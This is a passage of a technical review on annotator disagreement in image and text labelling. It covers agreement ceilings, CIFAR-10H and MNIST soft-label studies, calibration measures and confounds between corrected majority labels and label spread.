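If everyone agrees on 90 of 100 images and people split 60 to 40 on the rest, the ceiling for matching one randomly chosen person's label is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 96\%$. A model that always gives the most common answer reaches this ceiling, and it could score 100% against majority labels. A score of 98% against majority labels is therefore consistent with the 96% ceiling, which applies to individual people's labels. With a larger panel, the more common answer to a 60–40 image is more likely to match the majority label, but its chance of matching a single person stays at 60%.

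The best model agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. If people split 60–40 between two labels for an image, two random people agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while a model that always gives the more common label agrees with a random person with probability 0.6. A model can thus beat the average annotator on this measure without detecting anything that people miss.

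The ceiling also explains the ECE of Baan and colleagues' oracle. The oracle's accuracy against majority labels is 1 in every bin, so its ECE is 1 minus its average confidence, or $1 - A_{\max}$. An ECE of 0.25 means no model could agree with a random annotator on more than about 75% of those sentence pairs. On CIFAR-10H, fewer than one answer in ten differs from the original label, so the ceiling is above 90%.

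With few votes, the largest observed share tends to be too high. If people split 60–40 on an image, the largest share among six voters averages about 0.67. Data from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) show the size of the problem. Five people judged 225 pairs of a photograph and a sentence, deciding whether the sentence followed from the photograph, contradicted it or did neither.

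| Votes for the three answers | Pairs | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 92 | 1.0 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 68 | 0.8 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 46 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 11 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 8 | 0.4 |

The average of the largest shares is 82%, which overstates the ceiling. A cautious alternative is to predict that each person will give the most common answer among the other four, breaking ties at random. On the same tallies, this is correct 74% of the time. This figure tends to be too low because the most common answer among four people may not be the most common in the population. The true ceiling is probably between 74% and 82%.

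### Ordinary networks on CIFAR-10H

When Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H in 2019, they first tested eight networks trained only on CIFAR-10's one-hot labels. For seven, cross-entropy was 0.46 to 0.82 against the human answers and 0.10 to 0.26 against the original labels. The eighth, Shake-Shake, was the state-of-the-art network in the group but was not among the three closest to the human answers. Averaging all eight networks' predictions gave a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the human answers, better than any single network. Peterson and colleagues concluded that ordinary training does not teach networks how people's answers are distributed.

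The gap between the two sets of scores exaggerates how much further the networks are from people than from the labels, because even a perfect model would have some cross-entropy with the human answers. The average entropy that Singh and Pakrashi report for CIFAR-10H corresponds to about 0.17 nats. Subtracting it leaves a divergence of about 0.29 to 0.65 for the single networks and 0.24 for their average, so the networks are still further from people than from the labels.

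*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) uses as a reference point a predictor that is given only each photograph's majority class and outputs the average human distribution for that class. Every photograph that people mostly call a cat therefore gets the same ten probabilities. This predictor is 100% accurate against majority labels, but its divergence from the human answers is 0.095 nats because it ignores differences between photographs in the same class.

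All of the 2019 networks did worse than this. The comparison favors the predictor, because no network can identify the majority class with certainty, and the test images were not exactly the same. Still, it suggests that much of the networks' divergence came from wrong or overconfident answers rather than from failing to detect which cat images are more ambiguous than others.

Dogah's results for images fit this reading only in part. Three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 needed a temperature 1.26 to 1.32 times higher to match people than to match ordinary labels, so they were still somewhat overconfident after the usual correction. But the higher temperature improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 (from 0.139 to 0.136 for ResNet-50). One temperature for all images cannot fix a wrong answer, and ResNet-50 was wrong about 11% of the time. It also cannot distinguish a cat that everyone recognizes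 from one that people dispute. Dogah warns that calibrating on majority labels systematically misstates reliability. The language results, with gaps of 0.045 to 0.134, support this much better than the image results do.

Singh and Pakrashi tested whether models disagree on the same images as people do. They fine-tuned eight networks from three families on single labels. All eight gave the same label to 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H photographs, while the human annotators all agreed on 35.7%. On 50.4% of the photographs, the networks agreed but the annotators did not. Singh and Pakrashi call these cases a critical failure because any rule that refers images to a human expert when models disagree would miss them.

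The 50.4% is a poor measure of that failure because it compares eight networks with about 51 people. At the 2% rate of wrong clicks assumed earlier, 51 people would disagree on 64% of photographs, but eight people would disagree on only 15%. The eight networks disagreed on 16.5%. They disagreed on about 22% of the photographs that people contested and 7% of those that people agreed on, so their disagreement carries some information about where people disagree.

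Across CIFAR-10H and the face images of FER+, the rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and the entropy of people's answers ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Disagreement between the models had only a modestly stronger correlation with that entropy. A model's low confidence is therefore some indication that people would disagree, but relying on it alone would miss many contested images.

A different training goal may help a model match human label distributions. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. Each learned both to predict the class and to estimate how typical an image is, in proportions set by $\alpha$, from 0 (only the class) to 1 (only the image). Cross-entropy with the CIFAR-10H answers was lowest at $\alpha = 0.8$, although none of the networks had trained on human distributions.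 The researchers tentatively suggest that people hesitate over unusual images, which a network recognizes better if it has learned what images normally look like. A network that is less confident about everything would also get a lower cross-entropy, so a fair test would first tune each network's temperature.

They compare their networks with a human "ceiling" of 0.55 nats, the cross-entropy between independent groups of annotators, and describe it as irreducible disagreement. It cannot be a limit for models, because three of the 2019 networks scored below it without having seen any human distributions, and the entropy of the answers is only about 0.17 nats. The figure is probably so high because a small group's answers are a noisy forecast of another group's. If nobody in one group says "dog" and somebody in the other does, the loss is infinite unless the researchers replace the zero with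 a small number, and the result then depends on that number.

Anyone who tests a model on CIFAR-10H should keep its labels out of training and tuning. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) does this and checks that the images and human answers are in the same order. It reports separate results for the 5,607 photographs on which people disagreed, whereas Singh and Pakrashi count 6,435. The counts should match if both used the same votes, so scores on the disputed photographs may not be comparable between papers.

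### Multimodal models on contested items

Riedler and colleagues used their photographs and sentences to test 13 models that accept both images and text. They gave each model the three possible answers as lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. Accuracy against the majority answers was 45% to 62% with the photographs and 70% to 91% when a caption replaced the photograph.

When models were given photographs, their average total variation distance from people's answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.56. By the tallies above, a program that ignored the photograph and gave each of the three answers a probability of one-third would score 0.50. The best models were therefore only moderately closer to people than this program, and the smallest Gemma 3 model was further away.

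Much of this distance is error. The models recognized only 4% to 42% of the contradictory pairs, and many therefore put most of their probability on an answer that few people gave. Their uncertainty also tracked people's poorly. Riedler and colleagues measured human uncertainty by the entropy of people's answers and by how unsure people said they were, and its median rank correlation with the entropy of the models' predictions was 0.15. With photographs, Molmo2-8B was the most accurate model, but InternVL3.5-8B was closer to the human distributions despite being 3 percentage points less accurate.

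Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) report in *Rethinking Ground Truth* that larger models often match people's answers to contested questions less well than medium-sized models do. They asked two families of models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed. On the three questions with low human agreement, such as whether a post was intolerant, they compared the models' average answers with people's.

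| Brier score (lower is better) | Intolerant | Meant to amuse | Meant to provoke thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The pattern holds for Gemma on two questions and for Qwen on one. The scores are also poor in absolute terms. Ruiz and colleagues describe the score as a mean squared error, and by that definition a program that always answered 50% would score 0.25 at worst. The larger Gemma model scored worse than 0.25 on two of the three questions. The method may be part of the reason, because it estimated each probability from five yes-or-no answers by the same model instead of using the probabilities the model assigned. A model that assigns "yes" a 70% probability may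 answer "yes" all five times.

### What a handful of votes can measure

So far the human shares have stood for what people in general would answer, but a researcher only has the shares $\hat p$ from $m$ annotators. If the annotators answer independently, the average measured divergence of a model is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + H(p) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\hat p)\big].$$

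The last two terms have a positive sum because entropy calculated from a small panel's votes is too low on average. For a 60–40 image with six votes, the sum is 0.095 nats. This raises the average score of a model that predicts the exact shares from 0 to 0.095, that of the 0.65 model from 0.005 to 0.100, and that of the 0.99 model from 1.18 to 1.27. With 51 votes, the sum is only about 0.01 nats.

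The added amount doesn't depend on the model, so it favors no model on average. Differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The same is true of the Brier score, whose inflation is $(1 - \sum_c p_c^2)/m$, or 0.08 for six votes on a 60–40 image. For single-choice votes, researchers can remove this on average by subtracting

$$\frac{1 - \sum_c \hat p_c^2}{m-1}$$

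from each image's score. In the digit study, one person could divide an answer between several digits, so the inflation there is probably somewhat smaller than these figures.

A worse problem with total variation distance is that it can favor the wrong model when the panel is small. Suppose 90% of people choose one class and a researcher asks five of them. A model that gives the class its true probability of 0.9 has an average distance of 0.118 from the observed shares, while a model that gives it a probability of 1 has a lower average distance of 0.100. Baan and colleagues call the measure a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected score. This holds when the true shares are known, and nearly holds with their 100 votes per item, but not with five. Riedler and colleagues' distances may therefore slightly favor overconfident models.

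Baan and colleagues also show how to judge whether a distance is large. For each sentence pair, they drew 20 of the 100 votes, treated each label's share of them as a model's prediction, and scored these predictions against all 100 votes. RoBERTa's errors were far larger than those of the 20-vote samples, with or without temperature scaling. This standard is a little too strict because the 20 votes are also among the 100, but a researcher can avoid the overlap by scoring against the other 80. With six votes per image, the test would have to compare three people with three others, and samples that small would be too noisy to set a useful standard.

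## Separating corrected labels from the effect of training on distributions

Label distributions can also serve as training targets. Suppose a photograph's original label is "cat", but 60% of new annotators call it a dog and 40% a cat. Replacing the one-hot label with this soft label changes the top class from cat to dog and also spreads the target over both classes. If a network trained on soft labels does better, the cause could be the corrected top classes, the spread, or both. This matters in practice because new majority labels would be enough to get the benefit of corrected top classes.

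Pavlovic and colleagues argue that earlier studies conflated the two effects. To separate them, they added a third kind of target, a one-hot label for the new mode. If $A_O$, $A_M$ and $A_S$ are a network's accuracies after training on original labels, new majority labels and soft labels, then

$$A_S - A_O = (A_M - A_O) + (A_S - A_M).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new modes, and the second is the effect of the spread. All three accuracies must be measured against the same test labels, because a change in those labels would add a third effect. How the total change divides between the two effects also depends on the order of the steps. The digit study did not include a fourth target that has a human spread but keeps the original class as the most probable. Such a target would show whether the spread helps as much without the new modes.

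### The 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10H

The best-known evidence for soft labels comes from Peterson and colleagues, who trained eight network architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10H. They split its 10,000 photographs into ten equal parts, trained each architecture ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and averaged the results. They trained control networks on the same photographs with the original one-hot labels. Because CIFAR-10H covers CIFAR-10's test set, they tested the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. They also built a harder test, ImageNet-Far, from ImageNet classes only loosely related to CIFAR-10's, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse".

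| Test set | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, soft | Cross-entropy, one-hot | Cross-entropy, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improved accuracy for every architecture on every test set. The networks trained on them were also much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

The control used the original labels, so label changes could explain some of the accuracy gain, but only a little. The majority label differs from the original for about 0.8% of CIFAR-10H photographs, or about 72 of the 9,000 in each training run. A gain of one percentage point on CIFAR-10 is 500 more photographs classified correctly, so if the changed labels alone produced it, each of the 72 would have to make the network right on about seven more test photographs.

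The choice of test labels also suggests that corrected labels don't explain the gain in accuracy. Peterson and colleagues scored both groups of networks against the original CIFAR-10 labels, so a network could not gain by agreeing with annotators where they had overruled those labels. Learning the annotators' most common labels would sometimes have lowered its score. The missing control is still a gap in the experiment, but it probably doesn't change the conclusion about accuracy.

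A second experiment in the same study included a target close to the missing fourth one. Peterson and colleagues first trained networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10H photographs with different targets. One target was the average human distribution for the photograph's class. These class-level labels spread some probability across other classes, but the original class keeps the largest share because the great majority of answers match it. Another target came from mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their one-hot labels in the same proportion, without any human answers. The table shows the cross-entropy with human answers on held-out photographs for four of the architectures.

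| Fine-tuning target | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet | Pre-activation ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original one-hot labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Class-level soft labels | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Soft labels for each image | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Class-level labels account for 60% to 74% of the improvement from one-hot labels to individual soft labels. Most of the improvement in fit to human answers therefore required neither changing any photograph's most probable label nor knowing which photographs people found difficult. The rest comes from the individual distributions, including the few whose most probable label changed.

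Peterson and colleagues conclude that mixup was less effective than any method using human information, but it beats the class-level labels in two of these four columns. They give no accuracy figures for this part and say only that human labels did not reduce accuracy. The accuracy gain may therefore be specific to networks trained on only 9,000 photographs.

They also tested the fine-tuned networks on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Under the simpler of two attacks, soft labels raised accuracy for five of the eight architectures (for example, from 24% to 35% for Wide ResNet) and lowered it for two (for example, from 22% to 19% for PyramidNet). Cross-entropy fell by roughly half, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because a less confident network has a lower loss when it is wrong.

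### Three targets for handwritten digits

Pavlovic and colleagues ran their comparison on three small networks: one with a single hidden layer of 128 units, one with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and LeNet. They trained each on 2,131 MNIST digits or 1,738 synthetic ones, and repeated every run with six random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of the data. They kept the networks small so that memorization would not hide the differences between targets.

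The following table starts with networks trained and tested on the original MNIST labels and ends with networks trained on soft labels and tested on the new majority labels. It includes only contested digits, and "unsure" counts as half a "yes".

| Change, in percentage points | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test labels | +3.18 | +2.38 | +1.41 |
| New modes in training | +1.67 | −0.35 | −0.18 |
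| Spread in training | +0.89 | +4.93 | +2.91 |
| Total | +5.74 | +6.96 | +4.14 |

Training on the new modes made little difference. It raised the accuracy of the simplest network and slightly lowered that of the other two. The spread of labels helped all three, by 0.9 to 4.9 points.

Pavlovic and colleagues instead attribute a substantial share of the accuracy gains on MNIST to the change of mode during re-annotation. The split in the table, calculated from their accuracy figures, suggests that most of this effect comes from the new test labels rather than training on the new modes. That also weakens their criticism of the CIFAR-10H experiment, which kept the original test labels throughout.

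On contested digits, models trained on soft labels also beat those trained on new majority labels by 0.9, 3.9 and 3.9 points when scored against the original MNIST labels. The benefit of training on the label distribution therefore does not depend on the new test labels.

Pavlovic and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant for the two larger networks on contested digits, but otherwise modest compared with the variation between runs. For the simplest network, the gain of 0.9 points becomes a loss of 1.0 if "unsure" counts as a full "yes".

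The variation between seeds also leaves out chance in which digits ended up in the test set, because all the runs used the same 189 contested test digits. LeNet's gain of 2.9 points amounts to between five and six digits. If two networks disagree on 20 of the digits, with only one of them correct each time, this chance typically shifts the gap by four or five digits. The direction of the effect is plausible because it recurs in all three networks, but its size is very uncertain.

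### The same comparison for synthetic digits

The new majority labels matter more on Ambiguous-MNIST, where about a third of them changed. All figures here use the new test labels.

| Network | Contested: new majority labels | Contested: spread | Unanimous: new majority labels | Unanimous: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | +1.31 | +4.60 | +13.96 | +6.04 |
| Two hidden layers | +0.74 | +6.31 | +8.96 | +7.08 |
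| LeNet | +4.43 | +4.38 | +14.79 | +3.96 |

The new majority labels add 0.7 to 4.4 points on contested digits and 9.0 to 14.8 on unanimous ones. On contested digits, the spread adds another 4.4 to 6.3 points. The new majority labels probably help more on unanimous digits because these have a clear answer, so a network that has learned the classifier's mistakes is plainly wrong. On a contested digit, replacing one debatable label with another changes less. The reported percentages imply that only 80 of the test digits are unanimous, so the gain on them corresponds to 7 to 12 digits.

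The control isolates the effect of corrected labels less well on Ambiguous-MNIST than on MNIST, because Ambiguous-MNIST's original targets are the classifier's probability distributions rather than one-hot labels. Replacing them with human majority labels changes the top class and also removes the probability given to other classes. Removing that probability hides part of the benefit of the new top classes if it was useful, and accounts for part of the apparent benefit if it was misleading. Training on one-hot labels for the classifier's top class would have separated these effects.

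Soft labels help even on unanimous test digits. Those digits' own labels have no spread, so the benefit has to come from the training digits. A one-hot label marks a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 as a 4, which may put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. A soft label avoids this, and the better boundary may then help with clearer digits. On MNIST the same effect is smaller, at 1.2 to 1.9 points.

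### Closer probabilities

Pavlovic and colleagues consider calibration the main benefit of soft labels. The table shows how closely LeNet's predictions match the human distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Brier score.

| LeNet trained on | Divergence, contested MNIST | Brier score, contested MNIST | Divergence, contested synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.214 | 0.290 | 1.612 |
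| New majority labels | 1.661 | 0.281 | 0.905 |
| Soft labels | 0.669 | 0.189 | 0.479 |

On contested MNIST digits, the divergence falls by 1.545, and the new modes account for 36% of that drop. They account for only 9% of the improvement in Brier score. The difference probably comes from a few digits where a network trained on the original labels gives almost no probability to the numeral that people see, an error that divergence penalizes very heavily. The confound therefore has a substantial effect on divergence, though it barely affects accuracy on MNIST, and a comparison without the third target would have overstated the benefit of soft labels.

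The new majority labels account for more than half of the improvement on the synthetic digits. On unanimous MNIST digits, LeNet's divergence is about the same for all three targets (0.178, 0.175 and 0.181), so the better fit to contested digits did not make LeNet worse on unanimous ones.

A network trained to match human distributions should match them better on new digits, so part of this result is expected. A fairer test is to score the networks against the original one-hot MNIST labels, which neither human target was built to match. On contested digits, LeNet's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.370 after training on soft labels, compared with 0.454 after training on new majority labels and 0.425 after training on the original labels. The other two networks show the same advantage for soft labels, so the improvement does not come only from matching the annotators.

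The networks trained on one-hot labels are a weak baseline, however. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would give a divergence of at most 2.3 on any image, and less on images that people label differently. LeNet trained on the original labels scored 2.214, about as bad, even though its top prediction matched people's most common answer 74% of the time. Its probabilities must have been extremely overconfident. Temperature scaling would have reduced this overconfidence without new labels, but Pavlovic and colleagues did not include it. The drop from 1.661 to 0.669 therefore shows the advantage of soft labels over an uncalibrated network, and the advantage over a temperature-scaled one is probably smaller.

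### Steadier confidence and human doubt

To see how the targets affect training, Pavlovic and colleagues trained the networks for 40 epochs and recorded their confidence in each digit over the last five epochs, across all six seeds. On contested synthetic digits, LeNet's average confidence was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.61 with soft labels. Its confidence in individual digits also varied less with soft labels. Predictions hardly changed across those last five epochs, so most of the variation came from differences between seeds.

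They describe this as more stable convergence across runs, which is true of the probabilities but not of accuracy. On contested test digits, soft labels reduced the divergence's standard deviation across seeds for all three networks on both datasets (from 0.061 to 0.023 for LeNet on MNIST), but the standard deviation of accuracy rose in four of those six cases. This is a reason to use soft labels when reproducible probabilities are needed, but not when only the top answer matters.

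The networks' confidence also correlated with the annotators' doubt. For LeNet, the measure was the rank correlation between its confidence in a digit and the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once.

| LeNet trained on | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | −0.70 | −0.68 |
| New majority labels | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| The classifier's distributions | – | −0.09 |

A negative correlation means that the network was less confident on images that more people were unsure about. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that networks trained on soft labels are uncertain about the same images as people. But their method, dataset cartography, tracks the network's behavior on its training images, whose soft labels already reflect the annotators' doubt. In both datasets, the share of unsure annotators correlates at about 0.76 with the entropy of the soft labels, so a network that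 only reproduced those labels could reach a correlation close to the one observed.

The result for majority labels is more informative. Those labels record no disagreement, yet the network was less confident about the digits that people doubted. The classifier's distributions do have a spread, but their near-zero correlation shows that it evidently falls on different digits from those that people find hard.

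To check their results beyond digits, Pavlovic and colleagues trained four other networks on CIFAR-10S, including a small ResNet and a vision transformer. Confidence again varied less between seeds with soft labels than with majority labels from the same answers. The paper shows this pattern in plots, without correlations or accuracy figures, so it extends the finding about steadier confidence to photographs but not the findings about accuracy or calibration.

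### Photographs with the mode held fixed

Singh and colleagues also held the mode fixed in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. They selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs spread as evenly as possible from low to high entropy, then trained one group of classifiers on the full label distributions and another on the majority labels from the same votes. All the classifiers were small and used image features from DINOv2, a pretrained network that was not trained further.

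Over ten seeds, training with soft labels instead of majority labels reduced the divergence between the predictions and people's answers from 0.596 to 0.406. It did not improve accuracy, which was 78.14% with soft labels and 78.51% with majority labels. The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and that of the human answers rose from 0.353 to 0.493. Singh and colleagues measured this on test photographs, so it is better evidence than the digit study's correlations that a network can learn where people disagree.

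The data are too imprecise to conclude from the missing accuracy gain that corrected modes produced the gain in the 2019 experiment. The reported significance test implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 1.0, which only just includes the one-point gain that Peterson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The training also differed. DINOv2's features may already reflect that cats resemble dogs more than trucks, whereas a network trained from scratch on a few thousand images can learn this from the soft labels.

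The same comparison on text gives mixed results for accuracy and consistent ones for divergence.

| Collection | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Reduction in divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 78.51% | 78.14% | 32% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 51.75% | 55.30% | 13% |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 52.00% | 51.98% | 16% |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the photographs alone, and the average of the three is about 20%. They also chose the training settings separately for each kind of label. For the photographs, the learning rate was ten times as high for majority labels as for distributions, which may have contributed to the majority-label classifiers' overconfidence.

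Wright and Augenstein compared training on expert labels, majority labels and soft labels, testing the models on text from sources outside the training data. In toxic comment detection, models trained on majority labels from new annotators scored almost 20 F1 points lower than models trained on the original annotations, and using soft labels from the same new annotators recovered much of the loss. In part-of-speech tagging, training on expert labels alone worked best. Some of the soft labels came from models that weight annotators by reliability, which can also change the most probable label, so these results do not isolate the effect of the spread.

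### Human distributions or any softer target

Keeping the most common label fixed shows whether spreading probability over several labels helps, but not whether the spread has to come from people. Any target that discourages extreme confidence might bring similar benefits, and the digit study has no control for this on MNIST. Some of the best evidence comes from Collins and colleagues, who trained three networks on 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied the labels of only 900, nearly all of them among the most contested, and kept the original labels for the rest. The table gives the cross-entropy between the networks' predictions and the CIFAR-10H answers for 3,000 other photographs.

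| Labels for the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-hot labels | 2.026 | 0.18 |
| Random labels | 1.770 | 0.16 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.599 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10S, about 6 annotators | 1.369 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 annotators | 1.325 | 0.07 |

Giving every class the same probability provides no information about what a photograph shows, but it still produced 61% of the improvement that the CIFAR-10H labels did. Most of the benefit on this measure therefore came from no longer training the networks to be certain about difficult photographs. The human answers account for the rest, a difference larger than the margins of error.

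The confound is also more serious here than in the 2019 experiment. If most of CIFAR-10H's roughly 80 mode shifts are among its most contested photographs, up to about 9% of the varied labels had a mode that differed from the original label, compared with 0.8% of the labels that Peterson and colleagues used. Collins and colleagues did not train on the new majority labels alone, so part of the advantage of the human labels could come from corrected labels.

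They did test label smoothing, which takes a fixed share of the probability from the original label (here 5%) and divides it equally among all the classes. Smoothing never changes the most probable label and needs no annotators. In this comparison, networks trained on human labels were given one annotator's answer at a time.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy with CIFAR-10H | Calibration error | Cross-entropy with CIFAR-10S |
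|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 1.368 | 0.175 | 2.674 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.293 | 0.194 | 2.459 |
| CIFAR-10S | 1.281 | 0.184 | 2.355 |

Label smoothing had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10H, while human labels gave better cross-entropy on both sets of answers. The margins around label smoothing's two cross-entropies are wide (0.19 and 0.33), so the advantage of human labels is not secure on either set. Collins and colleagues argue that smoothing cannot show that a deer is more likely to be mistaken for a dog than for a ship. The CIFAR-10H results support them, since all four networks shown matched people better when trained on distributions for individual photographs than on class averages. For someone who wants only a less overconfident classifier, though, smoothing is easy to try before collecting new annotations.

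### How many annotators the benefit requires

The results for CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H differ by 0.044, less than the margin of either, although CIFAR-10H had more than eight times as many annotators per photograph. Collins and colleagues conclude that a few people who state probabilities can replace many who each choose one class. Pavlovic and colleagues cite this work to support their finding that about six annotators are enough to improve calibration. But they never varied the number of annotators, so their experiment shows that six can help but not how much fifty would add.

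The claim is also about detailed answers, not six single clicks. Their advantage is clearest with very few annotators. With one annotator per photograph, a CIFAR-10H label is one-hot, while a CIFAR-10S label still records that person's doubt. On held-out CIFAR-10H photographs with small changes designed to cause mistakes, the average loss was 19.20 with single clicks and 12.57 with detailed answers. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is no longer clear once annotators' working time is taken into account.
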